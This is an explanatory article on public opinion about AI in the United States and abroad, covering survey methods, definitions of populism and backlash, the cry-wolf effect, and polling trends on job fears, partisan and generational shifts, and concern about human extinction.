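# Public opinion on AI risk, the question of a populist backlash, and whether repeated warnings lose credibility

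## What counts as a backlash, and what counts as crying wolf

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) includes what ordinary people expect the technology to do to their work, their communities and, in the most extreme case, human survival. In the United States, more people view AI negatively than positively. Researchers and company executives have repeatedly warned in public that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some commentators conclude that a populist backlash is under way. Some also conclude that those giving the warnings have cried wolf, and that fewer people will listen next time.

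Negative opinion of AI is not enough to show that there is a populist backlash or that warnings have lost credibility. People may dislike AI without ever voting on it, protesting against it or blaming anyone in particular for it. They may also stop trusting an executive who warns of disaster but still fear the disaster. Negative opinion, political mobilisation and loss of credibility each need separate evidence, much of which comes from surveys.

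### How a survey supports a claim about a population

Pollsters can interview about a thousand people and draw conclusions about all the adults in a country because they select people at random. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so statisticians can estimate how far the sample's answers are likely to be from those the whole population would have given. The usual measure is the margin of sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half. If pollsters drew 100 such samples, the true figure would fall within the margin of the sample's figure in about 95 of them.

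A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American professional body for pollsters. For a subgroup of 200 within that sample, the margin is 6.9 points. Doubling the sample to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about one point. Comparisons over time are less certain than single figures because both surveys have sampling error. The margin on the difference between two samples of 1,000 is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% in the share of people worried about AI between two such polls doesn't show that opinion has moved. The margin also excludes errors from bad questions and bad interviewing, which nobody can quantify.

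Many polls, including many on AI, use opt-in panels. Volunteers sign up to answer surveys, often for small payments, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. The margin of sampling error does not apply to these polls because nobody knows how likely each person was to end up in the sample. Some pollsters report a "credibility interval" instead, which looks like a margin of error but, as AAPOR cautions, depends on assumptions that may be hard to check.

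Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, with 29,937 American adults in all, against 28 figures known from government sources. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6. The gap was much wider among adults under 30, for whom the opt-in samples missed by 11.2 points and the probability-based panels by 3.6.

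In a December 2023 poll by The Economist and the polling company YouGov, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". The result made international news but was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that when the question was repeated in the same words on a randomly recruited panel of 5,140 adults, 3% of the under-30s agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

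Pew's explanation is "bogus respondents", people who rush through a survey to collect the reward and tend to answer yes whatever the question. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. In Pew's comparison of panels, 15% of the young adults in the opt-in samples answered yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions. Such respondents distort estimates of rare opinions most, so a finding that a small share of people hold a startling view deserves the most suspicion. Suppose that 15% of a sample says yes to everything and that 3% of the rest hold some rare view. The poll will then report 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.03, or about 18%. If half of the rest held the view, the poll would report 57.5%.

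Opt-in polls sometimes match or outperform probability panels. YouGov has pointed to an earlier Pew comparison in which one opt-in sample outperformed all the others and Pew's own probability panel, and Pew grants that opt-in polls can do about as well as other methods at election polling. Pollsters who run probability panels know the chance that an address receives an invitation but not the chance that the person living there accepts it, and people active in politics accept more often. All three probability panels in Pew's study overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, so they may also overstate how many people would act on a grievance about AI.

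The opt-in method has probably become riskier since those comparisons. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer 2026), a conference talk by a pollster hostile to such panels, cites a team that found signs of AI bots in 6% to nearly 20% of cases on several panels, and in 41% on one. Langer also says that YouGov failed to apply its fraud checks properly in a 2024 survey that seemed to show young people returning to church, and had to apologise.

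A poll's wording matters even when its sample is good. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) shows how much results depend on whether people can choose a middle answer. Pew asked Americans whether they were more excited than concerned about AI, more concerned than excited, or equally both; 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. Part of that difference arises because being excited about AI is not the same as expecting it to do good. But a middle answer always draws people from both sides, and it can draw more from one than the other. Comparing a poll that offers one with a poll that does not can therefore suggest a change of opinion where there is none.

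### Populism and backlash

Political scientists mostly follow the Dutch scholar Cas Mudde, who in *Populism in Europe* defines populism as an ideology that divides society into two hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. This is more specific than everyday usage, in which "populist" can mean crude or merely popular. Mudde calls the ideology "thin-centred" because it contains few ideas of its own and is combined with fuller ones, such as socialism or nationalism. A rival school follows the theorist Ernesto Laclau and treats populism as a form of political speech, though Mudde thinks the two schools differ less in their empirical work than in their theory.

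The moral element matters most here. According to the University of Oslo's guide to populism, populists distinguish the people from the elite by moral status, whereas socialists do so by economic position. A householder who opposes a data centre because it may raise the electricity bill is defending an interest, and may accept that the company and the council have legitimate interests too. The complaint becomes populist when the householder says that a self-serving class of technology executives and politicians is imposing AI on decent people who never asked for it.

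"Backlash" is a looser word. Mansbridge and Shames (2008), in *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, note that it ordinarily means a conservative reaction to progressive change, and look for a definition without that slant. Karen Alter and Michael Zürn call a movement a backlash only if it wants to return to an earlier state of affairs, has extraordinary goals and tactics, and has entered mainstream debate. Johanna Speyer objects that a backlash defined this way is hard to tell apart from other kinds of resistance.

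The most exact definition comes from research on gay rights in the United States. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) reserve the term "opinion backlash" for cases where the public turns sharply and lastingly against a policy or group because an event has threatened the existing order. To test for one, they showed people, at random, one of four invented news stories: a court legalising gay rights in Oregon, the state legislature doing the same, a gay pride parade, or, for comparison, a gun control policy. They then measured how warmly people felt towards gays and lesbians and whether they supported same-sex marriage. They also surveyed a new sample in the days after the Supreme Court's favourable rulings of June 2013. They found no backlash, even among groups already inclined to dislike gays and lesbians.

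In 2010, Iowa voters removed three judges over a ruling that legalised same-sex marriage, and national news outlets called it a classic backlash. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) argues that organised groups opposed to gay rights drove the result by mobilising people who already agreed with them. According to the paper, journalists and scholars use "backlash" for both a shift in public opinion and a counter-attack by existing opponents. The authors concede that it is hard to design a test that cleanly separates the two.

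The same confusion can arise over AI, where a lost vote or a cancelled project may reflect new anger, better organisation among existing opponents, or both. Here, a backlash means opposition that grows in reaction to a development and shows in people's actions as well as their survey answers. Opposition can be real even when the campaign behind it is well funded and organised, but the funding and organisation make an election result weaker evidence of what the wider public has come to think.

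### Salience, or how much an issue weighs

People often don't act on their opinions, largely because they have opinions on many more things than they care about. Salience is the weight people give an issue when nobody prompts them, for example when they vote. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) explains the idea with a standard model of voting, in which a voter likes a candidate less the further apart the two stand on each issue. Each distance is multiplied by the weight the voter gives that issue, and a voter's weights add up to 1. If a voter stands 10 units from a candidate on AI and gives AI a weight of 0.01, that disagreement lowers the voter's rating of the candidate by 0.1. A disagreement of one unit on the economy, with a weight of 0.4, lowers it four times as much.

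Those weights are hard to measure. The most common method is to ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. In American data from 1973 to 2000, mentions of the economy rose when the economy weakened. Mentions of an issue can also rise just because other problems have faded. Another method is to ask people directly how important an issue is to them, but respondents can call every issue very important, as Alex Kustov and James Dennison explain in Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers. Stated importance is also an uncertain predictor of how people later vote.

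An issue with low average salience can still have political consequences. Kustov and Dennison describe "issue publics", small groups who care intensely about one subject, turn out to vote on it, write to their representatives and give money. They cite American gun control, where new measures have majority support but repeatedly face a smaller, more determined opposition.

### Four tests for a populist backlash

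Together these definitions yield four tests, each of which needs different evidence.

- Opinion has worsened. Pollsters put the same question to comparable samples at two dates, and the negative share grows by more than the margin on the difference. A low opinion of AI that has always been low does not pass.
- The issue has gained salience. More people bring up AI without a prompt, or give it more weight when they choose a candidate.
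- People blame an elite. They see AI as something that a self-serving few are doing to everyone else. Worry about jobs or electricity bills does not pass by itself, and neither does the belief that AI companies are careless.
- They act on it, by voting, protesting, giving money, or turning up at planning meetings.

Opposition that passes every test except the one about blame is a backlash, but not a populist one. Bitter talk about technology billionaires is only populist sentiment unless votes or protests accompany it. The evidence of opinion and the evidence of action should also concern the same people. If opinion sours in the cities while long-standing opponents of development fill the meetings in a rural county, a national poll and a local protest are not evidence of a single movement.

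### The fable and its two readings

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy keeps tricking the villagers into running to save his flock. When a wolf does come, they ignore his shouts, and it eats the sheep. The moral of the Greek version is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. People now also accuse someone of crying wolf for sincerely warning of a danger that then failed to appear.

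A liar's false alarms carry no information about the danger, whereas a sincere forecaster who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% should expect nothing to happen nine times in ten. If that forecaster gives five separate warnings and is right about the odds each time, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the disasters happens. Five such outcomes would therefore be weak evidence against the forecaster, but strong evidence against someone who had put the chance at 90% each time. Many public warnings are only that something "could" happen, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Whether a 10% warning is worth acting on also depends on the burden of the precautions and the harm they would prevent.

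A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by the event it warned of, whatever the speaker believed. This includes some warnings that worked, because people took precautions and prevented the disaster. A warning that AI could one day kill every human being has no date, so it cannot become a false alarm however many years pass without a disaster, and if it came true, nobody would be left to credit the speaker.

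The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings or respond to them. Major and Atwood, in *Understanding the influence of the “cry wolf hypothesis” and “false alarm effect”*, observe that researchers often use those two names interchangeably. To show that false alarms caused a drop in belief or response, a researcher has to compare people who lived through them with similar people who did not.

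The effect could also lower three separate things: belief in the danger, trust in the person who warns of it, and willingness to act. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing for people who work on disasters, likewise distinguishes trust in a message from trust in its source, and treats early action as a separate matter. A resident may think the weather service incompetent and still believe that tornadoes kill. Inaction is especially easy to misread, because people who fully believe a forecast may still have reasons to stay home. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) lists reasons people have given for refusing to evacuate, including travel costs, dangerous roads and fear of looters.

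### Two routes to lost credibility

Warnings can lose credibility when the predicted event does not happen. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency system mistakenly sent residents an alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. None came, which gave them a clear reason to doubt the next alert. Crying wolf in this sense requires a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong.

A speaker can also lose credibility before any prediction has failed, if the audience suspects their motives or sees them act in ways that contradict the warning. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, used the Hawaii episode to argue that whether people hear, believe and act on a warning depends in large part on the credibility of its source. It also recalled Cassandra, who correctly prophesied the fall of Troy and was ignored. If an executive says that AI may end humanity while their company keeps building more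 powerful AI, listeners have reason to doubt even the first warning. They may decide that the executive does not believe it, or is using talk of danger to advertise the product or win favourable regulation.

Timing helps to distinguish distrust caused by failed predictions from suspicion of the speaker's motives. Failed predictions can reduce trust only after the date has passed or the feared event has plainly not happened, whereas suspicion of motives can begin immediately and may even grow as the danger becomes more real. A forecaster with a poor record can respond by stating probabilities and dates and letting others check the results. That does little for speakers whom the audience thinks insincere, because they would have to change what their company does. One kind of doubt can also strengthen the other, since people who already suspect a sales pitch will take a year without the predicted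 harm as proof of it.

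## What surveys find about attitudes to AI

More American adults view AI negatively than positively, however pollsters word the question. Roser concluded this by comparing five surveys from 2026, all based on probability samples. Quinnipiac University telephoned randomly generated numbers. Pew, Gallup (with Bentley University), the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos used online panels with randomly recruited members. The Annenberg survey reached 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. The table covers the other four surveys.

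| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in day-to-day life | 55% | none | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
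| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

Gallup asked a similar question to Quinnipiac's but also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The share who saw more good was 25 points lower in Gallup's survey than in Quinnipiac's, and the share who saw more harm was 16 points lower. These two drops account for all but 11 points of the group who chose Gallup's middle answer, which matches the 11% who gave Quinnipiac no opinion. A middle answer may therefore attract about three-quarters of the people who would otherwise say AI does more good, but under a third of those who would say it does more harm. The comparison is rough because Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about day-to-day life by telephone, whereas Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) asked about society in general in a web survey.

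Much favourable opinion of AI seems to be weakly held, and lopsided ratios need careful reading. Pew's 52% to 9% is nearly six to one, but when people have to pick a side, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to one at Quinnipiac and 1.4 to one at Ipsos. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) lists another forced choice, an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57% of 1,000 registered voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite. These three pollsters worded their questions differently, but found negative shares within two points of each other. By contrast, the split in a Politico survey published in May was 43% to 33%.

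Strong opinions about AI are also mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Respondents were less negative about its effect on them personally, which 50% called good and 49% bad. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a similar gap from a February survey of 5,119 adults. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one.

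A clear majority also think AI is moving too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported in October on a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% gave that answer, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. In February, well before AI executives called for a slowdown in September, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, even though Pew let people say they were not sure and 16% did. Politico's figure was again lower, at 44%.

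### Whether opinion has worsened

Negative opinion of AI counts as a backlash only if it has grown. That growth is hard to trace because, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out, long-run comparable data on AI are rare. Pew has the best-known series. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the share who were more concerned had risen by 15 points, and the share who were more excited had halved.

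Nearly all of that change came in a single year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the annual figures for those mainly concerned: 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, and 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. The jump came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ipsos (2026) found the same timing in its AI Monitor, a yearly survey of several dozen countries. People in every country surveyed are more nervous about AI than they were five years ago, but almost all of the increase came in the first year.

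Some of the rise Pew reports may come from a change in the question. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Software that recognises pictures may well sound less alarming than what "AI" brings to mind in 2026. Pew nonetheless treats the answers as one trend.

Gallup's results are harder to reconcile with a steady decline in attitudes to AI. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, about the same as in 2023. The rise since 2025 is almost certainly real, since the margin of error on the difference between two random samples of 3,270 people each is a little over two points. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly followed a similar path, slipping from 31% to 27% in the latest year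 but remaining above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The series starts in the year when Gallup's respondents were unusually mild, so the rise may reflect a return of earlier hostility as well as new anger. The rise also reflects people making up their minds, as the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%.

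Two other sources go back to 2023 and show different trends. In the Ipsos monitor, the share of Americans who agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks barely changed, from 37% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. In YouGov's polling, negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but a trend within one panel is more reliable than any single figure from it, provided the mix of volunteers stays much the same. On balance, American opinion of AI worsened sharply around 2023. The series differ on whether it is worse now than it was then, and the random samples mostly suggest that it is not.

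### Democrats and Republicans have changed places

The national average can stay flat while opinion within groups changes a lot. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). In the June 2026 survey, whose party results Pew published in September, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned.

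The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. If the two parties' supporters are about equal in number, Republican concern must have fallen by roughly 10 points in those three years while Democratic concern rose by roughly 11.

The change of president is the obvious explanation for the shift in partisan attitudes. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center found that the figures were 61% and 74% in February 2026, under Donald Trump. But the share of Democrats with little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly also rose, from 59% to 65%, even though control of the companies had not changed. Among Republicans, it fell from 60% to 53%. Democrats may be reacting to the companies' closeness to the president, or to AI itself. They are also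 more likely than Republicans to want the government to limit environmental harm from AI, a concern that need not depend on who is president. The polls do not separate these causes. If the main cause is who is president, the pattern should reverse when the presidency changes party.

Other surveys also find Democrats more negative about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies. In the ABC News poll, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, while 51% of Republicans called it good. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the same. AI is therefore becoming a more partisan subject, though Republicans are divided over it rather than enthusiastic.

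### Young adults have soured most

Concern has also shifted between generations. The table shows the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited in Pew's surveys.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023 the oldest group was 19 percentage points more likely than the youngest to be mainly concerned about AI, but by 2026 the gap was four points. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points over the same period, which almost cancelled out the rise among the young in the national average.

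If each survey included 500 people under 30, the margin of error on a change would be about six points, so the eight-point rise between 2025 and 2026 would only just exceed it. Gallup's figures make the rise more credible. Among adults under 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point increase from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group. The share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

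Gallup also surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. According to Alberto's summary, 22% felt excited about AI, down 14 points from a year earlier, and 31% felt angry, up nine points. In May a graduating class booed a property executive, Gloria Caulfield, when she told them that AI was the next industrial revolution.

The most worried age group varies by question. In Pew's comparison of concern and excitement, people aged 65 and over are still the most concerned, by a small margin. But when Pew asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 48% of adults under 30 expected it to be negative, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. In the ABC News poll, 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, against 53% of people aged 40 and over. Older people may feel uneasy about AI in daily life without expecting it to damage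 the country. Younger people will live through more of those 20 years and have most of their working lives ahead of them.

### More people use it, and they worry anyway

Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and that roughly a quarter used them every day. Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys, but its figures for ChatGPT alone also rose every year, from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the same year that expectations of harm rose by 11 points.

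If 49% of adults use chatbots and 52% are mainly concerned about AI, the two groups could be almost entirely different people. The evidence that they overlap comes from narrower groups. Most adults under 30 use chatbots and most are mainly concerned, so some must be both. Among young people who use AI every day, excitement fell by 18 points in a year, more than among young people in general. In *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, da Costa reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates were both the heaviest users of AI and the most worried that it would take jobs.

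People who use AI can still dislike its effects on society. Three in ten adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. Opinion was more divided on creativity (21% helped, 11% hurt) and relationships (6% helped, 7% hurt). The Next Web (2026) quoted Jeffrey Gottfried, a research director at Pew, describing Americans as users who remain highly sceptical of what AI will do to society. Growing sales therefore do not refute the unfavourable polls, and those polls are poor evidence that people are about to stop using AI.

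AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. Alberto cites a Pew study from April 2025 in which 56% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of 5,410 members of the public. Experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it, so the gap does not by itself show that the public has misunderstood AI.

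### The harms people expect

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the share who do is growing. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% thought advances in AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% the year before.

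People worry much less about their own jobs. Only 30% of employed adults told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in 2025 and 24% in 2023. Most workers who expect AI to destroy jobs evidently think other people will lose theirs. This makes their anxiety easier to misjudge, because it could remain a general opinion about the economy or become a personal grievance if redundancies spread.

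Job loss is not the top concern in every survey. ABC News asked people to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI. Hacking of secure computer systems came first, with 73% calling the risk high, followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). Far fewer (33%) saw a high risk of human extinction. The ranking covers only the dangers the pollster included, so it doesn't show what people would have mentioned unprompted.

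In Pew's February survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Quinnipiac found that 76% of adults trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, barely changed from a year earlier. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education had risen from 54% to 64%. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said it of promoting innovation.

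One of Quinnipiac's questions comes closer to measuring populism. The share of Americans who said that the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Only 5% in both years said that those leaders did. People can feel unrepresented without believing that a corrupt elite is in charge, but a populist politician could appeal to that feeling.

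### Other countries

Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI. In September 2026 Pew published a survey of 37 countries, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). According to a Russian news summary of the results, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), 53% of people in Australia were mainly concerned, as were 52% in the United States and Brazil and 50% in Canada. In most countries more people were concerned than excited, and the exceptions were Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

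Five days later Gallup published a survey of 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The Pew and Gallup results can both be true because Pew's question offers a middle answer. When Pew asked it in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 42% chose that answer, more than the median for either side (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*). Many of those people could truthfully tell another pollster that they felt positive. In Gallup's own summary, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries despite the worldwide optimism.

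Opinion of AI worldwide may have been improving until recently. Axios reported Stanford University figures showing that the share of people who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. But in the newer Ipsos monitor, people had become less likely to think AI brings more benefits than drawbacks in 17 of the 28 countries covered in both 2025 and 2026.

Expectations of job losses do not explain which countries are most worried about AI. South Koreans are as likely as Australians to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (76% in both countries, against 71% in the United States). They are also the most likely of any country's respondents to think it will widen the gap between rich and poor. Yet more South Koreans are mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned, while Australians are the most concerned of all those surveyed.

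### Why Chinese respondents are so much more positive than Americans

The contrast between the United States and China is one of the widest in the Ipsos monitor, which surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April 2026. AI products and services excited 83% of Chinese respondents and 33% of Americans, and made 40% of Chinese respondents and 64% of Americans nervous. In China, 85% thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States.

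Part of the gap may come from who answers the surveys. Multi-country surveys usually interview people online, and the people in China who are easy to reach that way tend to be more urban, educated and affluent than the country as a whole. Such people like AI more. Ipsos found that higher earners were the least nervous and most positive, and Pew's 2025 survey found more concern among people with less education and those who seldom use the internet. But a skewed sample could not explain the whole gap. Even if the survey represented only the best-connected 60% of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other 40% was excited about AI, the national figure would still be about 50% (0.6 × 83), well above the American one.

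People in some countries are also more likely to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, and Ipsos asks respondents to agree or disagree. This might help explain the results in India, where 79% said AI excited them and 63% said it made them nervous. It doesn't explain China's results well, because people who agree with everything would also have said that AI made them nervous. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, and a survey cannot easily rule that out. However, AI excited 77% of respondents in Thailand, 76% in Indonesia and 74% in South Korea, so excitement can be close to China's level without Chinese politics.

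National income accounts for some of the pattern. Pew found concern most widespread in high-income countries, and Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that expectations of job losses are also more common there. GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey in which the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society and Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. It links the optimism to hopes of growth and opportunity. South Korea is again an exception because it is both rich and enthusiastic. Brazil is harder to place, since its people rank among the most hopeful in that survey but among the most concerned in Pew's.

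Ipsos suggests that trust helps explain attitudes to AI, and describes the United States as unusual in combining low trust with high nervousness. China fits this explanation, since 73% of respondents there trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 34% of Americans. But only 36% of South Koreans trusted companies to do this, and South Koreans were more than twice as likely as Americans to be excited about AI. Enthusiasm therefore doesn't require trust in companies, though trust in government might matter more.

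The explanation that best fits all three countries is whether people think AI has already changed their lives. In China, 85% said it had profoundly changed their daily life in the past three to five years, as did 75% in South Korea, compared with 36% of Americans. Ipsos also found that excitement was strongest where people expected AI to improve their country's economy. But people who like a technology may be quicker to credit it with changing their lives, so it is unclear which came first. The region's optimism is not new, since majorities in most of the Asian publics already saw AI as good for society in an earlier Pew Research Center survey, *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*. In the United States, chatbot use grew by about half between 2024 and 2026, but people did not become any fonder of AI.

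## Whether people believe AI could end humanity

People can dislike AI without thinking it could kill everyone, so belief in extinction risk needs separate evidence. The most useful record comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In spring 2026, 45% were very or somewhat concerned, almost the same share as three years earlier, though it had fallen by ten points in between.

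The first figure, from YouGov (2023), is based on an unusually large sample. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary for marketers, gives the lowest figure, and YouGov (2026) gives the latest national one.

| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
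| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Other YouGov polls also produced low figures. New Humanist, a British magazine, cites one of 39% from 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports 37% for March 2025.

Some of these samples represent all American adults and others only adult citizens. The difference seems to matter little, because YouGov switched from one to the other within about a week in April 2023 and found 46% both times. It also changed the questionnaire after criticism on social media and in the press. In the first poll, YouGov asked about extinction only after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoting an open letter on AI's "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, it dropped the question about intelligence, moved the letter after the extinction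 question, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. These changes could have cancelled each other out, but any one of them is unlikely to have had a large effect.

YouGov reports a margin of error of about 4 points for its recent opt-in samples. That is only a rough guide, but it implies that two such polls have to differ by about 5.7 points (√(4² + 4²)) before the difference means much. The fall to 36% and the recovery to 43% were both larger than that. The two-point rise since mid-2025 and the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 are too small to mean much.

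### Whether the fall of 2024 was a cry-wolf effect

If people had come to see the warnings of 2023 as false alarms, concern about extinction should have fallen as time passed without a disaster, then stayed low or kept falling until an event made the warnings look right. The people who had heard the most warnings should have become the most skeptical of them. Their other opinions of AI need not have changed.

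Concern fell but recovered within about six months of its lowest point, even though no catastrophe had confirmed the warnings. The share of people who were not at all concerned rose from 17% in April 2023 to 23% that November in YouGov (2023), and was back at 16% by April 2026. If people had permanently stopped believing the warnings, that share would have stayed high.

YouGov also first asked Americans the question in April 2023, shortly after the open letter appeared, so concern may have been at a peak and would have fallen anyway as the news moved on. In a British series with a reading from before the letter, the share of people who placed AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, according to New Humanist.

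General opinion of AI improved as fear of extinction fell and worsened as it rose, which suggests a broader cause. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43%. Gallup's respondents also became less negative and then more negative, though they were least negative in 2025. The failure of a predicted disaster to happen would not explain why people felt better about AI's everyday effects, or why they later felt worse.

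Some of the evidence fits the cry-wolf explanation better. In YouGov's polling, negative views of AI rose sharply after 2023, but concern about extinction ended where it had started. That concern may not have grown because people had expected a disaster that didn't come, or because the headlines of spring 2023 had already frightened most of the people who were likely to be frightened.

The change among young adults is more suggestive of warnings losing credibility. In April 2023, 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By April 2026, the figures were 43% and 44%. Young adults became less worried about extinction even as their general dislike of AI grew, which is roughly what would happen if they had stopped believing the warnings as time passed. But older people lived through the same uneventful years,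 and their concern rose by 14 points. The 2026 sample also included only 282 people under 30.

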